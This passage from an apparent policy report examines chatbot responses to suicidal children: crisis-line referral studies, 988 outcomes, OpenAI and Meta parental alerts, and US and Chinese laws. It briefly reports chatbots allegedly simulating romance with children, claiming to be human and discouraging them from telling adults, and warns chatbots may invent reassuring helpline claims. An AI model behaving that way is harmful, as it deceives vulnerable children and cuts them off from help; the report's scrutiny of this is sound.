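The self-reports may also be inaccurate. Some users had told Koko that it had misclassified them and that they weren't in crisis. When asked later, 40.7% of those who replied said they had used a crisis service, about the same share as among other users. Jaroszewski and colleagues suggest that some of these users were in crisis and had denied it. But some may have answered yes without contacting anyone. Users who had just read several messages in favour of calling may have felt more pressure to say yes, which would exaggerate the benefit of those messages. One of the three researchers, Robert Morris, co-founded Koko.

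A Dutch trial modelled on this one measured clicks instead and found no benefit. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) recruited people who had taken a test for suicidal thoughts on the website of the helpline 113. All were at least 16, had severe suicidal thoughts and were reluctant to contact the helpline. Nearly half of the 772 who finished the trial were aged 16 to 24.

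Participants chose their main reason for not wanting to talk to a counsellor, most often that their problems weren't serious enough. Some then read a message about that reason, with quotations from counsellors and from someone who had sought help, while others read standard advice. At the end, 33.1% of those who read the message and 35.7% of those who read the standard advice pressed a button for the helpline. The trial was too small to rule out a benefit of about four percentage points.

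The group that read the tailored messages said they were more likely to contact the helpline later, scoring 2.78 on a five-point scale compared with 2.55, but they didn't click more often. This is a reason for caution about Koko's result, which depends entirely on what users said.

Both groups pressed the button far more often than the test's ordinary users, fewer than 10% of whom go on to the page about contacting the helpline. The comparison isn't quite fair because the participants had volunteered for a study. But the last screen of the trial gave them only two choices, leaving or going to the helpline, and pressing a button may be easier than copying a number from the end of a paragraph. A chatbot could easily offer the same two choices.

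| Setting | What counted as use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who used a chatbot in a crisis (Ajmani and colleagues) | Reporting it in a written account | 0 of 53 |
| Koko, list of services only | Reporting it about 11 hours later | 39.8% of those who replied; 16.1% if nobody else used one |
| Dutch self-test, ordinary use | Opening the page about contacting the helpline | Under 10% |
| Dutch trial, standard advice | Pressing the helpline button | 35.7% |
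| ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and companion apps | Not published | Unknown |

None of these studies confirmed that anyone had reached a counsellor. The figures vary too much to average, and none is a rate for children using a chatbot.

Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues built another tool that uses fixed rules to respond to people's reasons for avoiding services such as 988 (*Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, 2024). A language model could also respond to reasons that weren't listed in advance, such as a girl's fear that her brother will hear her through the wall. But it could invent a reassuring answer about what the helpline does, and Zuromski and colleagues found no test of whether chatbots can respond to such reasons well.

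### Does talking to a crisis line help?

Zuromski and colleagues conclude that text-based crisis services with human counsellors reduce distress in the short term, and that young people find them helpful. They found too little evidence to say whether these services reduce suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

One of the services behind this conclusion is krisenchat, which children and young people in Germany can contact free at any hour by WhatsApp or text message. *Suicidal Ideation Among Children and Young Adults* (Kohls et al., 2022) reports that krisenchat's volunteer counsellors have professional backgrounds in health or social work. If a user is acutely suicidal, the counsellors consult an on-call doctor, therapist or social worker. Using the service therefore feels much like talking to a chatbot, but the child is talking to a person who can bring in other people.

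Texting seems to suit teenagers. Among the Koko users in Jaroszewski and colleagues' study who were known to have tried a particular service, more than three times as many had tried Crisis Text Line as a suicide hotline. A chatbot talking to a teenager should therefore mention a text line before a phone line, especially if the teenager just wants to chat.

Studies that measure distress before and after a conversation usually have no control group, because a crisis line can't ethically ignore some callers for comparison. This makes the results hard to interpret. People tend to contact a crisis line when they feel worst, so many would feel somewhat better an hour later even without the conversation. Those who leave early or skip the final questions may be the ones the conversation didn't help. Someone who finds a conversation helpful also may not be any safer the following week.

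Helpline records sometimes let researchers follow callers for longer. *Adolescent help-seeking on a psychological support hotline* uses five years of records on callers aged 10 to 19 from a hotline in Dongguan, China. Counsellors rated each caller's hope, psychological pain and suicidal thoughts, and the records show whether the caller contacted the hotline again or received a referral within 30 days. But the records can't show whether a child who never called again recovered or gave up on the hotline.

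It has been hard to show lasting effects even from much longer programmes. *Suicide Prevention in Youth* found no overall reduction in suicidal thoughts or attempts in any of the recent large randomised trials it reviewed. One of the programmes, a phone app called BRITE, did seem to help young people who had recently attempted suicide. One conversation with a counsellor probably wouldn't achieve more than these programmes, but a crisis line aims only to help someone get through a dangerous night and find further care.

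### Have fewer young people died since 988 opened?

In July 2022 the US replaced its national helpline's ten-digit number with 988. An analysis by Vishal Patel and colleagues, published in *JAMA* in April 2026, compared suicide deaths at ages 15 to 34 with the number expected from earlier trends. AJMC (2026) reports that 35,529 people in this age group died by suicide from the launch to the end of 2024, which is 4,372 (11%) fewer than the 39,901 expected.

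In the ten states where answered calls to the line increased most, deaths were 18.2% below the expected number, compared with 10.6% in the ten states with the smallest increases. The researchers still found fewer deaths than expected when they repeated the calculation without the pandemic years, according to Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline*.

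This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that 988 caused the decline. Michiko Ueda-Ballmer of Syracuse University, who wasn't involved in the study, told Scientific American that the states where more people use 988 may also be investing more in other kinds of suicide prevention. The decline in the low-uptake states was almost as large as the national one, which is another reason for doubt. 988 may have caused part of that decline, since these states also got the new number, but the pattern would also fit a modest effect of 988 on top of a wider fall in suicide.

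The expected number of deaths is also uncertain. *Public Awareness and Perceptions of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* (Aubel, Lund and colleagues, 2026) reports that the suicide rate among Americans aged 10 to 24 rose by 62% between 2007 and 2021. If a forecast assumes that such a rise will continue, any levelling-off will look like lives saved, whatever caused it.

The study is also mainly about adults, since only three of the twenty years of age it covers are under 18. PBS's *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch* (2026) gives the ages as 15 to 23, which makes the result sound more relevant to teenagers than it is. Because the national helpline already existed, the study can at best show the effect of making it easier to reach and better known, not what happens to a 15-year-old who contacts 988 because a chatbot told her to.

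### What might keep a teenager from a counsellor?

Many people still know little about 988. Ueda-Ballmer asked adults under 50 where they would look for mental health support, and far more named generative AI than 988. Aubel and colleagues also surveyed adults, so neither study shows how many teenagers know the number. A chatbot can tell a child that 988 exists, but the child may still not know who will answer, whether they can text or what the counsellor will ask.

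Waiting is a particular problem for a child referred by a chatbot, because the chatbot answers within seconds. If a boy texts a crisis line at 2 a.m. and gets no reply for ten minutes, he may go back to the chatbot and not try the line again. *Utilization and Operational Performance of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline*, a study of the service in Nevada, notes that state-level data on use and operations remain limited. Most states have no permanent source of funding for their call centres, so waits could lengthen as more people call. The risk of a long wait is another reason for a chatbot to stay in the conversation after giving the number.

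Some young people avoid helplines because they fear the counsellor will send the police or have them taken to hospital. Koko told worried users that such interventions happen in fewer than 1% of cases, and Scientific American cites a 2024 white paper that also found them rare. But that percentage covers everyone who contacts a helpline, including many who are in no immediate danger. The chance is presumably much higher for a child who has said he will act tonight. A chatbot can truthfully say that most contacts don't lead to such an intervention, but it shouldn't promise a particular child that theirs won't.

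Zuromski and colleagues add that suicidal young people may fear that the service will tell their parents. If a chatbot doesn't know when a service would do this, it should suggest that the child ask the counsellor before giving a name.

#### The closure of 988's LGBTQ youth service

A helpline can also change after a chatbot is trained. From March 2023, LGBTQ young people who contacted 988 could choose an option that connected them to counsellors trained to support them. The Trump administration ended the service in July 2025, while its use was increasing, according to KFF's *As HHS Restores the LGBTQ 988 Suicide and Crisis Line* (2026). It returned on 29 September 2026, after lawmakers and advocacy groups pressed the health department to spend $33.1 million that Congress had provided (NJTODAY.NEWS's *988 LGBTQ+ youth crisis line restored after 14-month gap* (2026)).

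NJTODAY.NEWS cites a 2026 survey by The Trevor Project, a suicide prevention charity for LGBTQ young people, in which 36% of respondents had seriously considered suicide in the past year and one in ten had attempted it. The charity had piloted the 988 option for LGBTQ young people, but the service has come back without the charity (Wise, 2026, *LGBTQ+ Youth Crisis Line Is Coming Back Without Trevor Project*). It is also unclear what transgender callers can expect. When The Advocate asked the health department, the department cited "gender ideology extremism" in its response.

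During those 14 months, a chatbot with information from 2024 might have told a gay teenager to press 3 for an option that no longer existed. One with information from early 2026 may now wrongly tell him that the option is gone. Either mistake could make a hesitant teenager give up on getting help.

### A trial that follows the whole chain

To find out whether a chatbot's referral makes children safer, researchers would have to compare different referrals and follow the children afterwards. They couldn't withhold the helpline from anyone, so every child would get the number and the instruction to contact emergency services. One randomly chosen group would get only this standard referral. The chatbot would also ask a second group what puts them off calling and respond to their answers. It could connect a third group directly to a counsellor.

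Each referral could include a link with a random code, so that the crisis line could count contacts from each group without learning who the participants were. Researchers would then ask every participant, including those who never made contact, about suicidal thoughts the next day, a week later and three months later. They would also ask whether the participant had told an adult. Because researchers would assign the referrals at random, a large enough difference between the groups would be due to the referral.

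The trial might have to be very large. Suppose 60% of participants would normally still have suicidal thoughts the next day, and talking to a crisis line lowers this to 50%. If a better referral led an extra 4.4% of participants to make contact, as in Koko's more cautious figures, the groups would differ by only 0.44 percentage points. Researchers would need almost 200,000 participants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, even if everyone answered the follow-up questions. If a direct connection led an extra 30% to make contact, about 4,200 per group would be enough. Suicide attempts are much rarer than suicidal thoughts, so a trial designed to detect a reduction in attempts would have to be far larger.

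Only a large chatbot company has that many suicidal users, so researchers would need its cooperation. A smaller study could still be useful. Zuromski and colleagues suggest following teenagers at high risk, such as hospital patients, with brief surveys several times a day about their mood, their suicidal thoughts and whom they had turned to for support. Participants could share their chatbot conversations or use a chatbot that the researchers run. The study would show what tends to happen after a referral, but without random assignment it couldn't show whether the referral caused it.

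Consent is a serious obstacle to such a trial. Koko's users had accepted only the app's general terms, which allowed it to share their posts for research, and Jaroszewski and colleagues ask how much users should know about such experiments. The Dutch researchers asked every participant for consent and excluded anyone under 16. Researchers normally need a parent's permission to study younger children, but asking for it after a child discloses suicidal thoughts would reveal them to the parent. If researchers enrolled only families who already knew, they would miss children who had told only a chatbot. They could instead enrol families through schools or clinics before any crisis, or ask an ethics board to waive the requirement for parental permission.

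Researchers also have to decide what to do if a child reports during the follow-up that she is about to attempt suicide. If they know who she is, they can send help, but she may be less honest as a result. If she is anonymous, they can do little more than give her the crisis line again. The records could also harm her if they leaked. Ajmani and colleagues argue that anyone handling such disclosures should keep as little data as possible and let users delete it.

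Nobody knows which referral is better, because the trials on Koko and in the Netherlands disagree about whether answering people's reasons helps. A trial comparing referrals would therefore not knowingly give any child the worse one, even if one later turned out to be worse. Companies already change their chatbots' crisis replies for millions of users at once, without a comparison group that would reveal a harmful change. Research with young people at high risk is also feasible. Gorka, Fuller and colleagues tested a planning session for suicidal crises, held entirely by chat, in *Feasibility Trial of a Single Session of Crisis Response Planning for Youth*.

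Without running a trial, companies could publish what percentage of users tap on a crisis line when they see one, by age group. Crisis lines could ask young people whether a chatbot referred them. Neither figure would measure whether anyone was safer, but if only 2% of teenagers tapped on the crisis line, a company could no longer treat showing it as an adequate response.

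## Should a chatbot alert a parent or connect the child to a person?

A child who won't contact a crisis line may still need someone to know about their suicidal thoughts. A chatbot company can make it easier for the child to reach a person, or it can contact someone itself.

| Option | Who has to act | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging the child to tell an adult | The child | ChatGPT and Meta AI do this |
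| One-tap contact with a crisis line | The child | Google has announced it |
| Warm handoff to a counsellor | The chatbot and the counsellor, with the child's agreement | Untested in the chatbots most children use |
| Review by company staff | Trained reviewers | OpenAI and Meta do this before sending alerts |
| Alert to a parent | The company, then the parent | ChatGPT and Meta AI, for families that have set it up |
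| Alert to another chosen adult | The company, then that adult | ChatGPT, but only for adult users |
| Call to emergency services | The company | Meta announced in July that it was building this |

### Helping the child reach someone

Encouraging a child to tell an adult leaves the decision with the child, but nobody knows how well it works. Zuromski and colleagues list several open questions, including whether a chatbot can recognise when involving a parent would be dangerous. Encouragement can also replace other help. Fowler reports that after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, ChatGPT more often urged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult, but the share of replies that referred them to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%.

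One-tap contact with a hotline saves the child from copying a number into another app. Zuromski and colleagues cite Google's 2026 update on its mental health work as an example of letting users contact a hotline from within the chat. The child still has to start the conversation with the hotline, and may have to repeat what they told the chatbot.

In a warm handoff, the chatbot would ask the child whether it may bring in a counsellor and explain who will answer. If the child agreed, the chatbot could send the counsellor a short summary and keep talking with the child until the counsellor replied. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which warm handoffs were significantly more effective than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. However, a healthcare provider made those handoffs, and a child may trust an introduction from a nurse more than one from a chatbot. A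 service for patients with depression also may not be prepared for a crisis at 2 a.m.

Connecting children to a person also requires enough counsellors. If a tenth of the estimated 1.2 million at-risk ChatGPT users a week accepted a handoff, crisis services would get 120,000 extra conversations a week. Unless companies helped pay for the staff, children who agreed to talk to someone would then wait in a queue. Zuromski and colleagues add that nobody has settled who is responsible for the child during the transfer.

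In early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that passed self-harm cases to the police or to direct human support. Features announced since then have changed this only a little. Google's relies on the user to make contact, and OpenAI's newer alerts go to a friend or relative, not a trained helper. Clinicians followed up alerts from the wellbeing chatbot Sona, but in a trial with adults. The general assistants that most children use still don't seem to connect a child directly to a counsellor unless the child takes the first step.

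### How OpenAI's alerts work

OpenAI introduced parental alerts in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. A parent and a teenager must first link their accounts, and Fortune (2026) notes that both have to opt in. Alerts are then on by default. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* describes what happens next:

1. Software detects messages that suggest a serious risk of self-harm.
2. A small team of trained reviewers looks for signs of acute distress.
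3. If they find them, the parent gets a text message, email or push notification.

The notification says there may be a serious self-harm concern, and it links to advice and crisis lines. It doesn't include the conversation, and parents can't read their child's chats through the linked account. In August 2026 OpenAI added alerts about eating disorders.

OpenAI hasn't promised to notify parents within a particular time. When the feature launched, MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death* reported that notifications were expected hours after the software flagged a conversation. OpenAI has since set a target of reviewing alerts in under an hour for Trusted Contact, a similar feature for adults.

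OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that a user aged 18 or over can nominate one adult, who has a week to accept. If the software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Reviewers then decide whether to send the alert, which contains the general reason and a request to check in, but no quotes from the chat.

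Trusted Contact warns adults before it sends an alert and lets them choose who receives it. OpenAI's guide to parental controls does not describe either feature for teenagers, who can link with only one parent or guardian at a time. Either person can end the link, which stops the alerts, but the parent is notified if the teenager ends it.

### What Meta, Google and Character.AI offer

Meta began alerting parents about conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, in July 2026. The alerts go to parents who use Instagram's supervision tools, at first in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, with other countries due by the end of the year. They extend a feature, reported in February (Ortutay, 2026), that tells these parents when a teenager repeatedly searches Instagram for terms about suicide or self-harm. By late October the alerts covered Instagram, Facebook and Meta AI, according to Scripps News'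 *Interactive* (2026).

At Meta, as at OpenAI, software flags a conversation and a person reviews it before the company alerts a parent. But the companies describe different thresholds. OpenAI's reviewers look for acute distress, while Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* says a subtle reference to hurting oneself can be enough, and that the company will alert the parent if the teenager's intent is ambiguous. The girl who wrote "kinda wish i could just not wake up tmrw lol" might therefore set off an alert on Meta AI but not on ChatGPT.

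Saltz and Leibowicz list parental controls for users of Google's Gemini aged 13 and under, but no alert about self-harm. Character.AI no longer allows under-18s to use open-ended chat. Features that depend on a parent's account don't work for a child who uses either product with a false adult age.

### Do the alerts reach parents?

The Youth AI Safety Institute got no alerts from its new parent-linked accounts, even when a tester wrote about needing a plan for suicide and kept talking for half an hour. Fowler reports that the institute received four alerts across all its tests, all from accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive subjects.

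OpenAI objected that the testers hadn't waited long enough, because a link between two accounts takes several hours to start working. In NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), Tom Siegel, who leads the institute, replied that several accounts had been linked for longer and still sent no alerts. The delay probably explains some of the missing alerts, but not the ones from those accounts.

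The Youth AI Safety Institute suspects that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is, but four alerts are too few to establish that. Reviewers may instead find it easier to recognise acute distress after weeks of evidence. In either case, an alert would be least likely when a child first discloses suicidal thoughts, which is also when the parents are least likely to know.

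Human review removes some false alarms, but it takes time and staff. The detector in the imaginary service described earlier flagged 11,410 of a million users in a week. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 950 hours, or a full week's work for 24 people. Reviewers would have to cover nights and weekends, because a flag raised at midnight is of little use if no one reads it until nine the next morning. A company that hires too few reviewers will have to raise the detector's threshold or let the queue grow, and parents won't be able to tell if it does either.

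### Why parents may need to know

Megan Garcia and the Raines learned how their sons had been using chatbots only after the boys died. Most young people who ask a chatbot for mental health advice don't tell a trusted adult about it.

A parent who knows that a child is having suicidal thoughts can make the home safer and stay with the child, even if the child won't call anyone. The parent doesn't need to read the chat to do this.

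Saltz and Leibowicz note that clinicians have a duty to break confidentiality when a patient is in imminent danger, and ask whether AI should do the same. OpenAI writes in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that it would rather sometimes alert a parent unnecessarily than stay silent.

The comparison with clinicians is imperfect because a clinician can explain the limits of confidentiality at the start, ask what will happen at home if the parents find out, and stay in the room while the child tells them. A frightened parent who gets a text message from a company has none of this help and has to work out what to say, knowing only that something is wrong.

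### What an alert can cost a child

Young people hide self-harm when they expect their parents to be told. Fox and colleagues examined this problem in 2022, before chatbots sent parental alerts, so their research can't show how many children would stop disclosing suicidal thoughts because of these alerts. Zuromski and colleagues also name fear of parental notification as a reason suicidal young people may not seek help. A child who stops mentioning suicide to a chatbot that can alert their parents might tell a friend instead, but might also turn to an app with no safeguards or tell nobody.

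It is hard to measure how many children hide suicidal thoughts because a chatbot might alert their parents. A company can count the alerts it sends and collect stories from grateful parents, but it has no record of the disclosures that children decide not to make. It could roughly check for this effect by comparing how often teenagers mention suicidal thoughts in the month before and the month after they link their accounts with a parent's. A sharp fall would suggest that some had stopped disclosing them, although mentions could also fall because parents linked the accounts during a crisis that then passed.

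Alerting a parent can endanger some children. If a girl is suicidal because her stepfather abuses her, an alert may reach him, or prompt her mother to question her in front of him. An alert could also lead a family to discover that a teenager is gay. OpenAI's alert wouldn't reveal this itself, because it leaves out the conversation, but his parents will want to know what is wrong and may demand his phone and read the conversation there.

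False alarms are another cost, and Meta accepts that its cautious threshold will sometimes alert parents without real cause.

Human review also makes the conversation less private, because a reviewer has to read at least some of what the child wrote. A child who thought she was talking only to software may feel betrayed when she finds out. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that chatbots lack the legal protections that cover medical records in the US, and that users often can't tell how long a company keeps what they disclose. A company that reviews children's messages should tell them so in plain words before they need help.

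### When should a company call emergency services?

In August 2025, OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. A month later, it was working out when it might contact emergency services, for example if a teenager's life was in imminent danger and it could not reach a parent. Its current guide to parental controls describes only alerts to parents.

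Meta has more experience with this from its social networks. In 2025 it alerted emergency services to more than 19,000 posts on Facebook and Instagram that suggested a credible risk of suicide. That figure doesn't measure how many people were in danger or received help from responders. In July 2026 the company said it was building the same ability for conversations with Meta AI, for both adults and teenagers.

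If a child has already attempted suicide and won't get anyone to help, a call to emergency services may be the only chance to save them. But responders need to know where the child is, and the child's account may list an old address or none. Sending responders can also be dangerous. Saltz and Leibowicz heard from people with experience of suicidal crises that emergency intervention is especially fraught for minority groups at higher risk of police violence.

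Because of these risks, a company should call emergency services only when a child appears to be attempting suicide or about to, and nobody closer can get there in time. It should ask for an ambulance, or a mental health team where one is available, and the chatbot should tell the child who is coming.

### Can a compromise protect both safety and privacy?

#### Alerts only for imminent danger

Alerting parents only when a child seems likely to act soon would cut false alarms and leave most conversations private. It would also limit alerts to the cases in which they are most likely to come too late. If a review takes 50 minutes and the parent reads the message ten minutes later, the alert would not protect a boy who meant to act within half an hour. There would be time to help a boy who plans to act next week, but his parent would not get an alert.

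A better threshold for alerting a parent would be a stated plan or intent, no matter when the child means to act. If the child only hints at suicidal thoughts, the chatbot can ask about them directly before anyone contacts a parent. Meta's policy of alerting parents in ambiguous cases makes more sense if the chatbot has already asked and the answer is still unclear.

#### Telling the child first

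OpenAI already warns adults before it notifies a trusted contact. A teenager would gain even more from a warning, because he could tell his mother himself or explain why she mustn't know. He also wouldn't learn about the alert from an angry or tearful parent.

After the warning, the child might take back what they said, unlink the account or attempt suicide before anyone arrives. A company can reduce these risks by finishing any review already under way, even if the child unlinks the account, and by keeping the chatbot in the conversation. If an attempt is in progress, the company should alert the adult and tell the child at the same time.

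If the company tells the child before alerting a parent, someone also has to handle the child's reply. If a girl writes that her father will beat her, a reviewer can't check whether this is true, and some children will say it only to prevent the alert. But a company that ignores such a statement may reveal a child's suicidal thoughts to her abuser, so it should withhold the alert from that parent and bring in someone else.

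#### Letting the child choose the adult

An aunt, a grandmother or a school counsellor can be that other person. Trusted Contact shows that the technical part is easy, and OpenAI could offer a version of it to teenagers. Deciding who qualifies is harder. A 14-year-old might nominate an 18-year-old boyfriend, or an adult she met online who wants her to keep secrets. Requiring a parent's approval would prevent some bad choices but would also let an abusive parent block the one relative who would believe the child.

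Schools or clinics could confirm that the adult a child nominates is suitable without telling the parents why the child chose that person. The adult should agree in advance and learn what an alert means, since someone who sees it the next morning can't help that night. An aunt in another city can't lock away anything dangerous in the child's home, so she may have to call someone who can.

A 17-year-old should have more say over alerts than a 13-year-old. Saltz and Leibowicz leave open whether both ages should get the same protections. One reasonable arrangement would be to alert a parent about a younger child unless there is a sign of danger at home, and to let older teenagers choose another adult to be alerted first. No study has compared such arrangements, so companies that introduce them should publish how often alerts are sent, how many are mistaken and how quickly they arrive.

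#### How this might work for one boy

A 16-year-old whose account is linked to his father's might tell the chatbot that he is gay, that his father would throw him out if he knew, and that he has chosen a day next week to kill himself. A system that alerts only for imminent danger might do nothing, while one that alerts every linked parent would prompt his father to come and question him.

The chatbot should ask whether he might act sooner and whether he is safe tonight. It should then tell him plainly that it can't keep a suicide plan secret, and ask which adult he would trust to know. If he names his aunt, it can help him call her, or the company can alert her if she has already agreed to be his contact. If he names nobody, a warm handoff to a counsellor would let him talk about who could help and what he is afraid his father will do. If he starts to act, saving his life takes priority over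 confidentiality, so the company should call emergency services and alert whichever adult can reach him fastest, even if that is his father. The company should still tell that adult only that he is in danger and needs someone with him now.

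## What does the law require chatbots to do?

Companies still largely decide how their chatbots answer a suicidal child. The first US law on the subject, New York's, took effect in November 2025. California's followed two months later and has become the model for several other states.

### California's SB 243

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243; California Legislature, 2025) has been in force since 1 January 2026 and covers "companion chatbots". It defines these as AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. The definition depends on what a chatbot can do, regardless of how the company markets it, so Eichen and Leong (*Adam's Law*, 2026) expect it to cover some general assistants as well as companion apps.

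The law exempts bots used only for customer service or business tasks, simple voice-activated speakers, and video game characters that can discuss only the game. According to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature, some analysts fear that the exemptions could also cover mainstream chatbots.

Under SB 243, a company may not let a companion chatbot talk to anyone unless the company has a protocol for preventing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the company must show a notification that refers them to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. It must also publish details of the protocol on its website. These duties apply to users of every age. The law doesn't require the chatbot to ask about suicide, stay in the conversation or help the user find an adult.

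If the company knows that a user is a child, it must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. It must remind the child at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. According to OpenAI's figures, very few teenagers talk to ChatGPT long enough at a stretch to see that reminder.

From 1 July 2027, companies must report annually to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report must give the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and describe how the company detects and responds to suicidal thoughts. The office will post the data online.

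Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and either their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

### Adam's Law

On 10 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a second law, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. OpenAI supported it. The law replaces SB 243's duties to known minors with a much longer list of duties, but keeps the requirement to refer users of any age to a crisis service.

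Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its new duties start on 1 July. The text published by CalMatters (2026) appears to repeal the old duties to known minors in January. If so, California will have neither those duties nor most of the new ones for six months.

From July, a company must either determine each user's age or give everyone the children's protections. Eichen and Leong expect apps to rely mostly on age information from the phone's operating system. For users who come through a web browser, the state's proposed rules would not let a company rely on asking for a date of birth. Companies should therefore be less likely to miss a 14-year-old who claims to be 30 than they are under SB 243.

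If the company determines that a child poses a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm to themselves, it must do at least one of the following:

- notify a linked parent, unless this could put the child at risk of serious harm, and tell the child that it is doing so;
- give the child a quick way to connect directly to 988 or an equivalent crisis line.

When a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, a company can either alert the child's parents or connect the child to a crisis line, although Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reported that companies will have to alert parents. Once a company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed, it must notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years.

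Other rules address conduct alleged in the Garcia and Raine lawsuits. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming to be human, or discouraging the child from taking a safety concern to an adult.

The law also limits children by default to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these limits, and there is no exception for a crisis. If a boy discloses a suicidal plan in the 58th minute, a company that applied the limit strictly would cut him off two minutes later. The company could argue that its duty to provide timely support allows the chatbot to continue, but the law doesn't settle which rule takes priority. Companies must also turn off memory between conversations by default, but they may still use information needed for the child's safety, which seems to permit OpenAI's safety summaries.

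Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can also sue over violations of most of the safety duties, though a claim for emotional harm requires serious distress. Large companies will need an independent audit by 2029 and every two years after that. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032, and these may include the makers of some of the companion apps that did worst in tests.

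### New York and the other states

Under the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), a company may not offer an AI companion without a protocol that makes reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation and self-harm. When the company detects them, it must refer the user to a crisis service. SB 243 only implies the duty to detect. According to Route Fifty's *AI therapy chatbots draw new oversight as suicides raise alarm* (2026), New York also requires a reminder every three hours that the chatbot isn't human, for users generally rather than only for known minors.

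New York's AI companion law covers systems that simulate a human relationship through sustained, personalised conversations. Mitrani explains in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* that the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

By the end of July 2026, another 16 chatbot bills had become law, out of about 100 introduced that year in 34 states. JCOTS lists Colorado, Georgia, Oregon and Washington among the states that modelled proposals on SB 243. Hanson's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* counts nearly a dozen states that require companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. None of these states sets a point at which the chatbot must end the conversation.

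The laws differ in who can enforce them and in what they require of a reply. California, New Hampshire, Oregon and Washington are among the states that let individuals sue. Connecticut will require companies to use "clinical best practices and expertise" when responding to suicidal users. This could cover the quality of the reply as well as whether it includes a phone number, but a company can't be sure in advance which replies a court would accept.

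California legislators also considered a more drastic approach in AB 1988, the bill on "crisis interruption pauses". After a credible crisis message, the chatbot would send nothing more until a human moderator had reviewed the message and decided what to do. This would involve a human, but a child who had just disclosed a suicidal plan would get no reply while waiting. A trade group opposed the bill because of its broad definition of companion chatbots and, according to the California State Assembly, asked for New York's definition instead.

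### Federal bills and the FTC

Congress had not passed a chatbot law by August 2026, when JCOTS reviewed the pending bills. The KIDS Act, which had passed the House, would require chatbots to give minors crisis resources, disclose that they aren't human and suggest a break after three hours. The GUARD Act would ban minors from AI companions.

The SAFE BOTs Act would require a protocol for referring minors to suicide hotlines. It would also order a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health, a question that existing research can't answer. But it would block state laws on the same matters. If Congress passed it in that form, it could replace parts of Adam's Law with a weaker national rule.

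In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, ordered several companies to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. The companies included OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The FTC can use the inquiry to obtain information that companies haven't published, but the inquiry itself doesn't require chatbots to respond to a crisis in any particular way.

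### China and Australia

In December 2025, China proposed a stronger duty than any in these US laws. If a user expressed suicidal or self-harm intent, a person would have to take over the conversation and the company would have to promptly notify a guardian or emergency contact, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*.

The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies published the final rules on 10 April 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The policy database Digital Policy Alert lists them as in force since 15 July. State news agency Xinhua (2026) reports that companies must detect emotional distress, intervene in crises and limit excessive use. Its summary doesn't mention a human takeover or a call to a guardian, but the rules may still require both, since "intervene" could include them.

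China's final rules also prohibit content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour or trigger extreme emotional reactions, as Macau Post Daily's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) reports. But the rules apply to services that offer "sustained emotional interaction" and exclude task-oriented uses such as education. A child who tells a homework chatbot about suicidal thoughts might therefore have less protection than one who tells a companion app.

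Having a person take over a conversation would also require many more staff than having one review it before an alert. If a person took over each flagged conversation in the imaginary service for half an hour, the company would need more than 140 full-time staff, compared with 24 for five-minute reviews.

Australia's rules focus on the material children can see. Since March 2026, industry codes registered by eSafety have required AI companion chatbots to have protections against sexual content and material promoting suicide or self-harm. Blocking this material is essential, but a chatbot that blocks it can still leave a suicidal child without help.

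The table compares the main duties in California, New York and China. The last column distinguishes China's draft from Xinhua's summary of the final rules.

| Duty | SB 243, in force | Adam's Law, from July 2027 | New York, in force | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Implied by the duty to refer | Implied by the crisis protocol | Reasonable efforts | Final: detect emotional distress |
| Refer | Crisis service | Crisis service, with timely support | Crisis service | Draft: access to professional support |
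| Remind the user it is an AI | Known minors, every three hours | Children, periodically | Users, every three hours | Not in the summary |
| Stop | Block suicide and self-harm content | Block encouragement of suicide; limit session length | No duty to end the chat | Final: limit excessive use |
| Alert | No | Linked parent, or offer a direct crisis-line connection | No | Draft: guardian or emergency contact |
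| Hand over | No | Direct crisis-line connection, or alert a linked parent | No | Draft: human takeover |
| Report | Annual referral count and protocols, from July 2027 | Audit summaries for larger companies | No | Not in the summary |

### Does a duty to refer reward the rote reply?

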